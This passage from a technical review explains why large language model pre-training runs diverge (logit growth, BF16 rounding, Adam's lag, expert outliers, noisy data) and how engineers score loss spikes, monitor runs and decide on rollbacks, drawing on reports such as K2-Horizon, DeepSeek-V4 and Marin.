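Speed was the main difficulty. With the open-source recipe, the chips achieved only 11.67% of their rated speed. Communication between chips took up about half of the measured operating time, and the kernels for DeepSeek's sparse attention spent most of their time moving data instead of calculating. The team raised utilisation to 34.22% by changing how the training was split across chips and rewriting kernels. Without that work, the same training would have needed nearly three times as many chip-hours. The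 team started from DeepSeek's finished weights, so its result is weaker evidence about pre-training such a model on Ascend chips from scratch, where a numerical fault would have much longer to do damage.

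## Why a pre-training run diverges

A run can diverge even when every chip works and the code has no bugs. The simplest reason is that the optimizer takes steps that are too long for the shape of the loss. A model with two parameters is enough to show how this happens.

### How long a step can be

Suppose that training has to make the product of two parameters, w₁ and w₂, equal to 1. The loss is

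$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2.$$

It is zero at (1, 1), at (3, 1/3) and at every other pair whose product is 1. These points form the floor of a long, curved valley. The walls are steeper in some places than in others, and the curvature measures how quickly the slope increases on the way up a wall. On the valley floor it equals

$$\lambda = w_1^2 + w_2^2,$$

which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 9.1 at (3, 1/3).

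At a small distance u from the floor, the slope is λu. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore gives

$$u_{t+1} = u_t - \eta\lambda u_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,u_t.$$

The distance shrinks only while ηλ is below 2. Above 2, each step crosses the valley and lands higher on the opposite wall. The same limit applies to computer simulations that use fixed time steps to model stiff mechanical systems, as Farid (2026) points out in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*.

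With a learning rate of 0.3, ηλ is 0.6 at (1, 1), so each step removes 60% of the remaining error. At (3, 1/3), ηλ is 2.73, so the error changes sign and grows by 73% with every step. The table shows two runs that start at (3, 0.34), just off the valley floor.

| Step | Loss at learning rate 0.3 | Loss at learning rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 18 |
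| 9 | 2.2 | 3 × 10¹³ |
| 12 | 0.015 | over 10³⁰⁰ |

The first run has a loss spike and the second diverges because their overshoots lead to different places. If r is the current error, w₁w₂ − 1, each step multiplies the imbalance w₁² − w₂² by 1 − η²r². While the size of ηr stays below √2, the imbalance shrinks and the parameters move to a flatter part of the valley. The first run ends near (1.69, 0.59), where the curvature is about 3.2 and a learning rate of 0.3 is stable. In the second run, ηr reaches 1.5 at the fourth step, and the imbalance grows from then on. Both learning rates would have worked near (1, 1), so neither is too high in itself.

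Farid compares a loss spike to a ball thrown out of a stiff valley, but marks the comparison as untested at scale. Real networks also tend to train close to the limit. When researchers compute each step from the whole dataset, the largest curvature typically rises to 2/η and hovers there, while the loss keeps falling unevenly. In a small transformer that Farid trained this way, the curvature in several directions was 5% to 14% above the limit, but the curvature along the actual step equaled the limit. A value of ηλ above 2 therefore does not by itself predict divergence. For a run to diverge, something has to keep pushing the network past the limit or corrupt its arithmetic, and researchers have found at least five ways this can happen.

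### Attention logits grow too large

In an attention layer, the network computes two lists of numbers for each token, a query and a key. The attention logit for tokens i and j is

$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where d is the length of each list. The softmax function then turns the logits into weights that add up to 1, by giving each token a share in proportion to exp(z). If there are two tokens and their logits differ by 1, the weights are 73% and 27%. If they differ by 10, one token gets 99.995%.

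At that point attention is stuck on one token. The weight p responds to a small change in its logit at the rate p(1 − p), which falls from 0.20 in the first case to 0.00005 in the second, so the layer gets almost no gradient that could move attention to other tokens.

*Small-scale Proxies for Large-scale Transformer Training Instabilities* (Wortsman et al., 2023) traced divergence at high learning rates to growth in attention logits. According to Zhang and colleagues, Wortsman's team could predict divergence early, because configurations whose largest attention logit had passed about 10,000 by step 2,000 were unstable at every model size the team tried. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the pattern in their own models and found that the logits grew because the queries and keys got longer, not because they pointed more nearly in the same direction.

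Query-key normalisation works because it rescales every query and key to a standard length before the network multiplies them, which limits the size of the logits. If each query and key has d entries with a mean square of 1, its length is √d, and no logit can exceed √d. That limit is 11.3 when d is 128, as in Zhang and colleagues' models, although learned scale factors can raise it. An alternative, QK-Clip, shrinks the query and key weights whenever the logits pass a set limit. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that normalising both the queries and the compressed keys made QK-Clip unnecessary.

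Normalisation doesn't protect attention from every numerical problem. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) describes runs in which rounding errors in the attention gradients caused trouble late in training.

### Output logits drift and rounding does the damage

The last layer of a language model gives each token i in the vocabulary a score, the output logit z_i, which is the dot product of the token's weight vector E_i and the final hidden state h. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities p_i.

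Google's researchers saw these logits grow out of control while training a model called PaLM. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, explain how the growth can ruin a run that looks healthy for most of its length. Their explanation starts from a property of the gradient,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial E_i} = (p_i - y_i)\,h,$$

where y_i is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all others. The probabilities add up to 1 and so do the values of y, so the gradients of all the output vectors add up to zero. Ordinary gradient descent moves some vectors one way and others the opposite way by amounts that cancel, and their average stays where it is.

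Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, breaks this balance because it divides each parameter's gradient by that parameter's typical gradient size. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and the gradients for one position in their vectors are −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to zero. On Adam's first step, the division turns them into −1, 1 and 1, which add up to 1. Later steps are less extreme, but the typical size differs so much between common and rare tokens that the average of the vectors keeps drifting. This drift adds the same amount to every logit.

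In exact arithmetic this would be harmless. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies each exp(z) by exp(c), and that factor cancels when the probabilities are computed. The gradients don't change either.

Most large runs do their matrix arithmetic in BF16, a 16-bit format that rounds numbers to eight significant binary digits. Neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, but 8 apart between 1,024 and 2,048. Chen and colleagues give an example with two logits, 0 and 1, which correspond to probabilities of 27% and 73%. If both drift down by 1,025, they become −1,025 and −1,024. BF16 stores both as −1,024, so the probabilities become 50% and 50%, and no later step in the calculation can recover the difference.

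The researchers trained models with 404 million parameters on 96 billion tokens, or about 240 tokens per parameter, at seven learning rates. In some runs at the higher rates, the loss followed the normal curve for most of training, then climbed steadily without recovering. They call this a time-bomb spike, and it counts as a divergence under the definitions used here.

To test whether rounding was responsible, they trained a 28-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens and changed only the precision of the output layer. "BF16 mixed" keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights but calculates in BF16. "BF16 true" also stores the output layer's weights and optimizer averages in BF16. The table gives the number of failed runs out of five, and a dash means the researchers report no result.

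| Learning rate | 32-bit | BF16 mixed | BF16 true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | – | – | 0 |
| 0.003 | – | 0 | 4 |
| 0.01 | – | 0 | 5 |
| 0.03 | – | 2 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The output logits also grew in the 32-bit runs, but none of those runs failed. This is good evidence that growth alone was not enough to cause the failures and that rounding was necessary. The threshold for failure was low. A run counted as failed if its loss on held-out text was at least 0.01 above its best value at three consecutive evaluations in the second half of training, so the table counts both slight deterioration and complete collapse as failures.

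The early sign is growing rounding error in the logits. Chen and colleagues measured it at regular intervals by recalculating the logits in 32 bits from the same hidden states and comparing them with the BF16 values. Before each failure, the difference grew by orders of magnitude while the loss still looked normal. It grew as the average logit became large relative to the spread between logits, so a team can also monitor that ratio, which takes less compute.

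Several fixes work. The z-loss, introduced with PaLM, adds a penalty of

$$10^{-4}\,\Big(\ln\sum_j \exp(z_j)\Big)^2$$

to the loss. For the logits 0 and 1 the penalty is about 0.0002 nats, and after the shift of 1,025 it would be about 105. Centring subtracts the average output vector after every step. The researchers' own proposal is to train only the output layer by gradient descent with momentum, in which a running average of past gradients sets the direction of each step. It scales all the gradients equally, so they still add up to zero. With BF16 mixed, each of the three prevented failure in all five repetitions at a learning rate of 0.1, and each kept the rounding error small.

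The fixes are not equally robust. At the highest learning rate for the 404-million-parameter models, only momentum descent remained stable, even after the researchers had tuned the alternatives. But it needs its own learning rate and a very high momentum setting, and with BF16 true it reached a noticeably higher loss than the other two fixes. Calculating the output layer in 32 bits is the most direct remedy, but it uses the most memory. The K2 Team's models have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, so the logits for one 8,000-token text take about 4 gigabytes in BF16 and 8 in 32 bits.

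Errors in calculating the loss probably also contribute to divergence. The researchers tried a corrected way of calculating the loss that prevents certain rounding errors in the gradient but does not stop the drift. With BF16 true, all five runs still failed, but later. With BF16 mixed, none failed before the end of training, although the rounding error in the logits kept growing.

### Adam reacts too late

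The division that makes the output logits drift can cause another problem in any part of the network. Adam keeps a running average v of each parameter's squared gradient g², and divides by its square root:

$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2, \qquad \text{step} = \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon}.$$

Here m is a running average of the gradient itself, β₂ sets how long past gradients affect v, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Small gradients make v small, which makes the effective learning rate, η/√v, large.

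Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, show how this leads to a spike. As part of the network learns, its gradients shrink and v starts to fall. The effective learning rate rises until it is too high for the curvature, and the gradients start to grow again. Because v mostly reflects past gradients, it keeps falling for a while and the steps keep getting longer. v catches up only once the gradients have become very large, and then the steps shorten and the loss comes down.

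They tested this on the simplest possible loss, θ²/2, whose curvature is 1 everywhere. Momentum raises the stability limit from 2 to

$$2\cdot\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1},$$

where β₁ sets the memory of m. At the usual β₁ of 0.9 that is 38. Across a range of learning rates, the loss spiked whenever the effective learning rate reached about 38. In one run it crossed the limit at step 782, and v went on falling until step 845. A steeper valley can't be the reason, since the curvature of this loss never changes.

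The length of the delay depends on β₂. With small gradients, v takes about 690 steps to halve at β₂ = 0.999, a common default, and only 14 at 0.95. When the researchers set β₂ to 0.5 and β₁ to 0.6, the loss oscillated near the limit but did not spike.

In larger models, Bai and colleagues measured the effective curvature along the gradient,

$$\lambda_{\text{grad}} = \frac{g^{\top}\hat{H}g}{g^{\top}g},$$

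where Ĥ is the matrix of curvatures after Adam's rescaling. In a small network, the largest effective curvature passed the limit at step 179, but the loss spiked at step 184, when the curvature along the gradient passed it too. A transformer with about 10 million parameters had seven spikes, and all of them coincided with a curvature along the gradient that stayed above the limit for three steps in a row. The third of those steps comes after the one for which they calculate the measure, so it is better at explaining a spike than at predicting one.

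Lowering β₂ from 0.999 made spikes less frequent in a model with 187 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The other remedy is to raise ε, which limits how far the division can lengthen a step. Raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 0.1 at the start of the spike suppressed it in the small network. Lowering the learning rate over time may not help, because the researchers proved that, for the simple loss, common schedules can't keep training stable when β₂ is close enough to 1.

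A replicator who follows a recent recipe has probably already applied the main fix, a β₂ of 0.95. Several large models use this value, and DeepSeek uses it for the parameters it trains with AdamW.

### Expert routing amplifies outliers

*DeepSeek-V4* reports "notable instability" in training the V4 models. Rollbacks helped only temporarily because the loss spikes came back. DeepSeek's engineers found that spikes always occurred together with outliers, unusually large numbers in the expert layers, and that the router seemed to make the outliers worse.

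They describe a vicious cycle without spelling out its steps. In one plausible version, an outlier changes which experts the router chooses, this affects which experts get trained and on what, and the next update makes the outlier larger. The router and the rest of the network do normally change together at every step.

DeepSeek's first fix, anticipatory routing, breaks this link. At step t, the current network processes the text, but an older version, from step t − Δt, determines which experts each token goes to. To avoid keeping two versions of a 1.6-trillion-parameter model in memory, the system loads the text for step t early, while the older version is still the current one, and stores the routing choices until they are needed. Anticipatory routing makes training about 20% slower, so the software uses it only after detecting a loss spike. It rolls the run back a short way, trains with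 anticipatory routing for a while, then returns to normal training. DeepSeek's description gives no value for Δt, so a replicator has to find one by trial and error.

The second fix, clamping, limits the outliers directly. Each unit in an expert multiplies two numbers, a linear part and a gate, so if both grow tenfold, the result grows a hundredfold. DeepSeek limited the linear part to between −10 and 10 and capped the gate at 10 throughout the training of both models. With these limits, a unit whose two parts would each have been 50 produces about 100 instead of 2,500.

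DeepSeek says both fixes stabilised training without making the model worse, but it published no comparison runs to show how much each contributed. It also says it is still an open question why they work.

V4's design also limits growth from layer to layer. The model carries four parallel copies of the hidden state and mixes them with a small matrix at every layer. DeepSeek found that an earlier version of this method was often unstable in models with many layers. Stretching the input by 10% at each of 61 layers would make it more than 300 times larger by the end. DeepSeek therefore allows only matrices with no negative entries whose rows and columns each add up to 1, which can't stretch anything. The constraint on the growth factor in looped models works in much the same way.

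### Noise in the training text

Web text contains long strings of random characters, such as file identifiers, and engineers have often blamed bad data for instability. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding random tokens to clean text. With the same settings but no random tokens added, none of their 20 repetitions diverged at any model size from 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters.

Noise tokens drawn from a set of only five caused far more divergence than those drawn from the whole vocabulary of 200,000, and it hardly mattered whether the five were common or rare. This may explain why Ru and colleagues (2025), who drew their noise from the full vocabulary, reported only slightly higher losses and no divergence. Inserting random tokens between the real ones did more damage than overwriting real ones.

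Depth increased the risk more than width did. A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of runs with only 5% noise, while a much wider 10-layer model was less sensitive even though it had more parameters. Leading models have even more layers. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, has 61, although it also has the normalisation that gave the best protection.

To learn how to tell noise from a learning rate that is too high, the researchers trained 540-million-parameter models that diverged for one reason or the other about equally often. They recorded the largest attention logit at step 1,000, just before the earliest divergence:

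| Cause | Largest attention logit above which some runs diverged | Size of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate too high | about 4,000 | grew with the learning rate |
| Noisy text | about 1,800 | did not grow with more noise |

Even when noise made every run diverge, the logits stayed below 4,000. A run that diverges with a logit of 2,500 therefore probably has a data problem, while one that diverges at 6,000 probably has too high a learning rate. The same thresholds held for dense models of three sizes and one mixture-of-experts model.

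A team can't simply copy these numbers. They are for step 1,000 of a particular schedule, and Wortsman and colleagues had found 10,000 at step 2,000 for high learning rates. The numbers also describe a configuration over 20 repetitions. Some runs in a configuration above the threshold had very large logits and still trained normally, so one reading from one run is weak evidence. The test doesn't work in models with query-key normalisation, because the logits can't grow that large.

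Cleaning the text is the best remedy, since noise also worsened the runs that didn't diverge. Where that isn't possible, query-key normalisation can prevent divergence. With 70% noise, all 20 runs diverged without it and none did with it. Because this method works by controlling the attention logits, noise probably causes divergence through the attention layers, though the study doesn't otherwise establish the mechanism.

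This kind of noise is spread throughout the text. It is less clear that a single bad batch can ruin a run, because a batch seems to trigger a spike only when the network is already in a vulnerable state. PaLM's developers found that batches that had set off a spike caused none when training resumed from a different checkpoint. Chen and colleagues later tried skipping the batches that set off spikes in a 162-million-parameter model, but new spikes soon followed. At the peak of one spike, the model's loss was 610 nats on the final fragment of the word "Commandery", and replacing the token before it with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7.

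### One cause or several

Chen and colleagues argue that several known fixes work for the same reason, because they keep rounding errors in the output layer small. For the failures they studied, the evidence is good. It would be a mistake to conclude that all instability comes from rounding in that layer, because other runs became unstable under quite different conditions:

| Unstable runs | Queries and keys normalised | Optimizer | Mixture of experts | Text |
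|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | AdamW, β₂ = 0.95 | No | Ordinary web text |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | AdamW, β₂ = 0.95 | Some | Random tokens added |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Yes | Mostly Muon | Yes | Filtered |

Runaway attention logits can't explain the first or third row, and expert routing can't explain the first, because those models have no experts. A slow β₂ of 0.999 can't explain any of the rows. Muon has no β₂ of this kind, because it doesn't keep an average of squared gradients.

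Researchers also disagree about how much expert layers contribute to divergence. Zhang and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models diverged about as often as dense models with the same number of active parameters. Some experts received more noise than others, but there was almost no correlation between the noise an expert received and the size of its outputs (−0.009 on average). DeepSeek blames the expert layers. Both may be correct, since Zhang and colleagues studied models with 16 experts per layer trained on noisy text, while DeepSeek's models had up to 384 experts and were trained on filtered text.

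Researchers also disagree about the loss itself. One hypothesis, which Bai and colleagues call "lower loss as sharper", is that the valley gets steeper as training progresses, so a learning rate that was safe at first eventually becomes too high. Bai and colleagues show that Adam can produce spikes even when the valley doesn't get steeper. They expect both effects to act together in large models, but nobody has yet separated the two.

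One cause can also lead to another. A high learning rate enlarges the attention logits and speeds up the drift of the output logits, and noisy text also enlarges the attention logits. A spike in a large run may therefore have more than one cause, and a fix that stops it doesn't prove which came first.

### What small models can show

Almost all the controlled evidence comes from small models. The largest models had 5.2 billion parameters in the noise study, 1.4 billion in the rounding study and 187 million in the Adam study. Measuring curvature takes so much compute that Bai and colleagues say they can't easily go much beyond 200 million parameters.

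Small models rarely diverge at normal settings, so researchers provoke divergence, usually with a high learning rate. In the rounding study, the lowest rate at which a run with BF16 mixed failed was 0.03, about 200 times the K2 flagship's peak rate of 0.00014. Narrow networks tolerate higher rates, but that explains only a small part of the gap. If the best rate is inversely proportional to width, a network would need a width of only about 29 for 0.03 to be equivalent to the K2 flagship's rate at a width of 6,144. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not fully transfer to the spikes that large models develop under ordinary conditions.

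Small tests can exaggerate the danger in some ways, but they can also understate it, partly because they are shorter. In the rounding study, the output logits grew more in longer runs, and 4 billion tokens were too few to reveal a failure that appeared after 16 billion. That longer run had about 570 tokens per parameter, and the K2 Team's models had even more, counting only the parameters in use. A drift too slow to matter in a short test could still do harm over a run of that length. Deeper models also failed more often in the noise study.

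The drift in output logits probably also occurs at full size. The problem was first noticed in PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, and the Marin project uses the z-loss in its recipe for a 535-billion-parameter model. It is harder to find out whether the drift eventually makes a run of that size diverge, because someone would have to leave out the z-loss and pay for a run they expect to fail.

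## Reading the early signs and deciding when to roll back

Small tests can't rule out trouble in a full-size run, so engineers have to watch the full run and decide after each spike in the loss whether to let training continue. *K2-Horizon* has the most detailed public record of such decisions. The K2 Team counted spikes even in stretches of training it later threw away.

### Scoring a jump in the loss

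The loss jitters at every step and drifts downwards over the run, so the K2 Team compares each value with the recent past:

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\;\mathrm{MAD}_t}.$$

Here y is the loss at step t, and m is the median loss over a trailing window that covers 1% of the run. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between the loss and m. Multiplying it by 1.4826 converts it into a standard deviation if the noise follows a bell curve. The formula uses medians because a few extreme values hardly move them, whereas a spike would raise the mean and standard deviation and make itself look less unusual.

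The team counts a spike when z exceeds 5. Normally distributed noise would exceed 5 about once in 3.5 million steps, and the flagship model trained for only 450,000. An episode lasts until z has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row.

In one published example, the flagship's loss jumped to 1.07 for a single step when its usual level was 0.89. The score was about 15, so one typical fluctuation was

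$$\frac{1.07-0.89}{15} = 0.012\ \text{nats},$$

and any loss above 0.95 would have counted as a spike. Training carried on unaffected. By the flagship's standards this was an ordinary event, since the median episode in the first phase of pre-training peaked at a score of about 17, and half of the episodes lasted four steps or fewer.

The excursion in which the loss climbed from 0.9 to 5.4 would score roughly 375 on the same scale, but its length was the greater concern, as the loss stayed above 2 for 151 steps. When the team abandoned that branch, it went back to a checkpoint about 2,100 steps before the trouble began, discarding about 2,500 steps in all.

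The K2 Team recommends judging spikes by width as well as height. According to *K2-V2*, narrow spikes often correct themselves, while wide ones sometimes lowered the model's benchmark scores later. The team therefore automated rollbacks only for wide spikes. The team doesn't report a controlled comparison, so the size of the drop in scores is unknown.

For the live run, the team used a cruder test than the z-score. Every 30 minutes, a program read the last 35 minutes of losses. It restarted the run if it found ten consecutive steps with losses above 0.97, at least one of them above 1.2. A looser test only sent the engineers a message, and it required five consecutive steps above 0.95, at least one of them above 0.99. The one-step jump to 1.07 would have triggered neither test.

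A replicator who copies the monitor has to reset fixed limits like these whenever the data changes. In the second phase, on a different data mixture, the flagship's average loss started at 1.10 and ended at 0.98. Nearly every step would have exceeded 0.97, and one noisy step above 1.2 could have set off a needless restart.

### What the K2 runs recorded

The table separates spikes on the path that led to the finished model from those on discarded branches. A rollback here means going back more than 250 steps, the usual distance between checkpoints. The K2 Team calls anything shorter a restart.

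| Run | Steps | Spikes kept | Spikes erased | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps | Deepest rollback (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 453 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 3.9 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 1.2 | 2,747 |
| 36B (experts) | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 2,072 |
| Flagship, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 13.8 | 4,217 |
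| Flagship, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 4.6 | 3,761 |

The number of spikes is a poor guide to how much trouble a run is in. The 3.7B model finished training after 225 spikes and one rollback, while the 32B model had fewer than half as many spikes but needed thirteen rollbacks.

The flagship's count of 184 erased spikes is also higher than the number of separate problems, because it rises each time a replay fails at the same place. The team resumed more than forty times from one checkpoint near the end of phase 1. If most of those attempts spiked, that stretch accounts for about a fifth of the total.

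Even a deep rollback costs little compared with the whole run. The flagship's deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps of 33.6 million tokens each, or about 141 billion tokens. That was 0.9% of its pre-training and represented about 14,000 chip-hours and $28,000 at the rates assumed earlier. The 7B model's deepest rollback discarded 441 billion tokens, 2% of its run.

Frequent rollbacks can add up, though. The flagship had forty, each discarding more than 250 steps but no more than the maximum for its phase. Together they discarded between 10,000 and 164,000 steps, equivalent to 2% to 36% of pre-training, not counting restarts.

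The logs also show roughly when to expect spikes. Most of K2-V2's spikes came in the first 40% of training, during which its learning rate had already begun to decline. The K2-Horizon runs that held the learning rate at its peak had 43% to 67% of their spikes in that period, not far from the 40% that an even spread would give. In the 0.9B model, whose rate declined throughout, the share was 91%. The team suspects that the constant rate explains the more even spread, but the models also differ in other ways. A replicator who uses a constant rate should keep engineers on call until the end of training.

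### Does the gradient norm give a warning?

Engineers usually watch the gradient norm alongside the loss. The norm measures the length of the gradient, and therefore how large a correction the current batch implies. If the norm rose well before the loss did, a team could act early.

The K2 Team tested this on the flagship by modelling the chance that a spike begins at any given step, controlling for how recently the run had restarted and how many spikes it had just had. When the logarithm of the gradient norm was one standard deviation higher over the last ten steps, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in phase 1 and 1.8 times as high in phase 2. High values 11 to 100 steps earlier made no measurable difference. The team adds that a rise so close to the spike may already be part of it.

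A signal of that strength makes a poor alarm. Phase 1 had 267 spikes over at least 210,000 steps, so a spike began at no more than about one step in 790. Raising the odds by a factor of 1.9 brings that to about one in 410, so most alarms would still be false. The warning is also short, because a flagship step would take about 12 seconds on a thousand chips, and ten steps would take about two minutes.

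Other developers have been more positive about the gradient norm. *K2-V2* lists it as one of three key signals, along with loss spikes and the overall size of the weights. Its evidence is that spikes in the gradient norm and in the loss were both more common in the first half of training, which doesn't establish that one preceded the other. Marin, an open-source model project, reports in a retrospective on its 32-billion-parameter model that gradient norms were usually around 0.2 and that much higher values "often foretold a loss spike".

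Both accounts can be right. Marin gives no lead time, so its high values may have come within the last ten steps. It also doesn't report how many high values led to nothing.

Marin's engineers found an earlier sign in the update norm, which measures how far the weights move after the optimizer has rescaled the gradient. Its spikes always came before those in the gradient norm. That order fits Bai and colleagues' explanation that Adam's steps become too long before the gradients grow. In their 10-million-parameter transformer, Adam's running average of squared gradients shrank by 0.0997% per step before each of seven spikes. With their settings, it would shrink by 0.1% per step if new gradients added nothing, so new gradients were barely affecting the average.

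Any raw measure of this kind needs a healthy run for comparison. *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* (2025) found that a size of weights, gradients or activations that preceded failure in one model could be normal in another. These measures often revealed a failure only once it was already critical. The paper proposes tracking how the inputs to a layer line up with the direction that the layer amplifies most. In its experiments, nearly all the inputs came to point the same way along that direction before the loss exploded, which gave an earlier warning than the usual measures of size.

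In pre-training, the gradient norm is more useful for limiting the damage of a bad step than for predicting one. Software can cap the norm within the step, and the K2 Team's software did so on 1.5% of the flagship's steps in phase 1 and 0.5% in phase 2. Warnings can come earlier in reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts them at 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks.

### When a replay fails at the same step

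Resuming from a checkpoint repairs a run and helps diagnose what went wrong. If the spike doesn't return, the cause was probably a passing numerical or hardware fault. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a mixture-of-experts model that uses 11 billion parameters per token, describes loss spikes that the run could not recover from. They often disappeared when the team resumed from a nearby checkpoint. The team traced the spikes to rounding in one calculation inside the Muon optimizer, and the spikes stopped after the team switched that calculation to a different 16-bit format.

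The flagship had a different kind of trouble near step 199,538. After the first spike, the K2 Team resumed training ten times from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Six of those attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked between there and step 199,542. In one, the loss rose from 0.9 to above 9 within a couple of steps. The team then went back to step 196,000, and the new replay passed the spot without a spike, as did four later resumes at step 199,500.

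The failures probably came from a combination of the text and the state of the network. A problem in the network alone would have been unlikely to occur within the same five steps each time. If the replays used the same text in the same order, the text alone can't explain the failures either, because the run later got past those steps. Going back further may have helped because small rounding differences had thousands of steps, rather than 38, to slightly change the network's state.

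Spikes returned after the fix, near steps 199,860 and 199,900 and then near step 200,520. For the last of these, the forty-odd resumes from step 200,500 failed, and only the rollback to step 200,000 helped.

Repeated short restarts can waste more time than one long rollback. If each of forty attempts took half an hour to fail and relaunch, a cluster of a thousand chips would lose 20 hours. The same cluster would lose about 14 hours to the flagship's deepest rollback. The K2 Team deliberately put no limit on how many times its monitor can restart from one checkpoint, so that an engineer could tell from repeated failures which checkpoint was bad. That works only if an engineer is watching the run.

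A replicator could instead double the distance after each failure, going back 250 steps, then 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. All five attempts would discard 7,750 steps in total, or 1.7% of a run as long as the flagship's. In the later episode, this method would have reached step 200,000 on the second attempt. In the earlier one, it might have needed all five, since the team doesn't report trying any distance between the nearest checkpoint and step 196,000.

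Rolling back requires old checkpoints. Each flagship checkpoint takes up about 4.5 terabytes, so keeping every one from the last 4,250 steps requires about 77 terabytes of storage. The K2 Team gradually deletes most older checkpoints, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps.

Some teams also skip the text around a spike. According to *COPUS* (2026), PaLM's developers had about 20 spikes, and each time they went back about 100 steps and skipped the batch that had set off the spike. Chen and colleagues found that skipping batches only delayed the next spike. They also tried ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss. The visible spikes disappeared, but the model learned less well.

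### Failures that the loss curve doesn't show

Relying on a running average can delay the discovery of a divergence. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) trained 125-million-parameter models in which some of the units perform logical operations. One run looked healthy at step 123,000 but diverged at about step 136,000. Its current perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose from 51 to 305 within 250 steps, while the average over the whole run rose only from 92 to 94.

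The arithmetic makes this unavoidable. If the last k of n steps have a loss that is Δ above the average, the average rises by about

$$\frac{k}{n}\,\Delta.$$

Loss is 1.2 nats higher at a perplexity of 305 than at 92. After 136,000 steps, 250 steps at the higher level raise the average loss over the run so far by about 0.002 nats, or 0.2% in perplexity, less than the 2% that Oskin recorded over the whole blow-up. His model is small and unusual, and he trained each version only once, but the formula applies to any run. A monitor should track the loss at every step, or at most average it over a short window.

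Even the loss at every step can look normal while part of the network fails. In the trials for Step 3.5 Flash, one or two experts in some deeper layers began producing much larger outputs than the others, yet the loss curve was almost the same with and without a fix. The developers found the imbalance by dividing the largest expert output in each layer by the median one. Limiting the experts' weights only postponed the growth, but capping the activations inside the experts stopped it.

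The opposite failure is an expert that stops contributing. The Step 3.5 Flash team found that the router could keep sending such an expert a normal share of the tokens while its outputs shrank towards zero, so traffic counts didn't reveal the problem. The ratio of the smallest expert output to the median gives an early warning. For drifting output logits, the early warning is the growing rounding error that Chen and colleagues measured.

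Detailed monitoring can slow training on a large cluster. On the 4,096 chips that trained Step 3.5 Flash, it produced nearly six million messages per step, and collecting them while training waited would have roughly doubled each step's duration. The team sent them to a separate server instead, which cut the delay to about a tenth of a second. With this monitoring and the fixes it led to, pre-training on 17.6 trillion tokens had one loss spike.

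Some faults lie outside the network. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), on training a 120-billion-parameter mixture of experts on eight chips, warns that the most dangerous failures in that run left the loss and checkpoint looking plausible. Regular benchmark tests can catch some of these faults, but a single bad result isn't enough reason to roll back. Midway through the first stage of mid-training, the K2 Team's 3.7B model dropped about 28 points on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge benchmark, and 15 on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, without any loss spike. Both scores had recovered by the next test.

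### False alarms from the data and the schedule

A jump in loss can also come from the training text rather than the network. Marin's training loss shifted to a new level near step 190,000 and stayed there, although nobody had changed the data mixture and the loss on held-out text hadn't shifted. The engineers concluded that their shuffling method, which took little compute, had put similar documents close together. They restarted from step 160,000 with a better shuffle and cleaner mathematics data, and the shift disappeared.

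Regular timing is another clue. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes sixteen small downward spikes in each phase of training. The developers had split each phase's data into sixteen equal parts, and duplicates sat at about the same position in every part. The repeated text was easier for the model to predict, and the developers saw no lasting effect on training. Two upward spikes at the very start came from passages such as a single token repeated for the full length of the text.

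Planned changes can cause short spikes too. In the COPUS experiments, the loss often jumped when the batch size grew, because the software raised the learning rate at the same time and Adam's running average needed a few steps to catch up. The loss recovered every time without intervention. A team should log every change of data, batch size and learning rate next to the loss, and check that log and the held-out loss before rolling back to a checkpoint.

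### When rollbacks stop working

The clearest sign that a team is losing control is that each fix lasts less time than the one before. Spikes return at the same step, the team has to roll back further, new problems start soon after each repair, and internal measures keep rising even when the loss looks normal. The K2 flagship showed the first three of these signs around step 200,000 and still finished, so they warrant action but don't prove that the run is lost.

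Marin's 32-billion-parameter model had worse problems. For about 70,000 steps, its loss spiked often but recovered quickly. Outside experts disagreed about whether the spikes mattered, and some told the team the run was doomed. The engineers lowered the cap on the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.2, then capped unusually large updates, then skipped them. These changes made the spikes milder but did not end them.

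A later spike, which a separate note by Marin calls the "Bad Spike", was tiny in absolute terms, but the loss did not return to its old level afterwards. Clipping could no longer prevent further spikes. The engineers had also accidentally switched off the cap on updates for a few thousand steps, which may have made matters worse.

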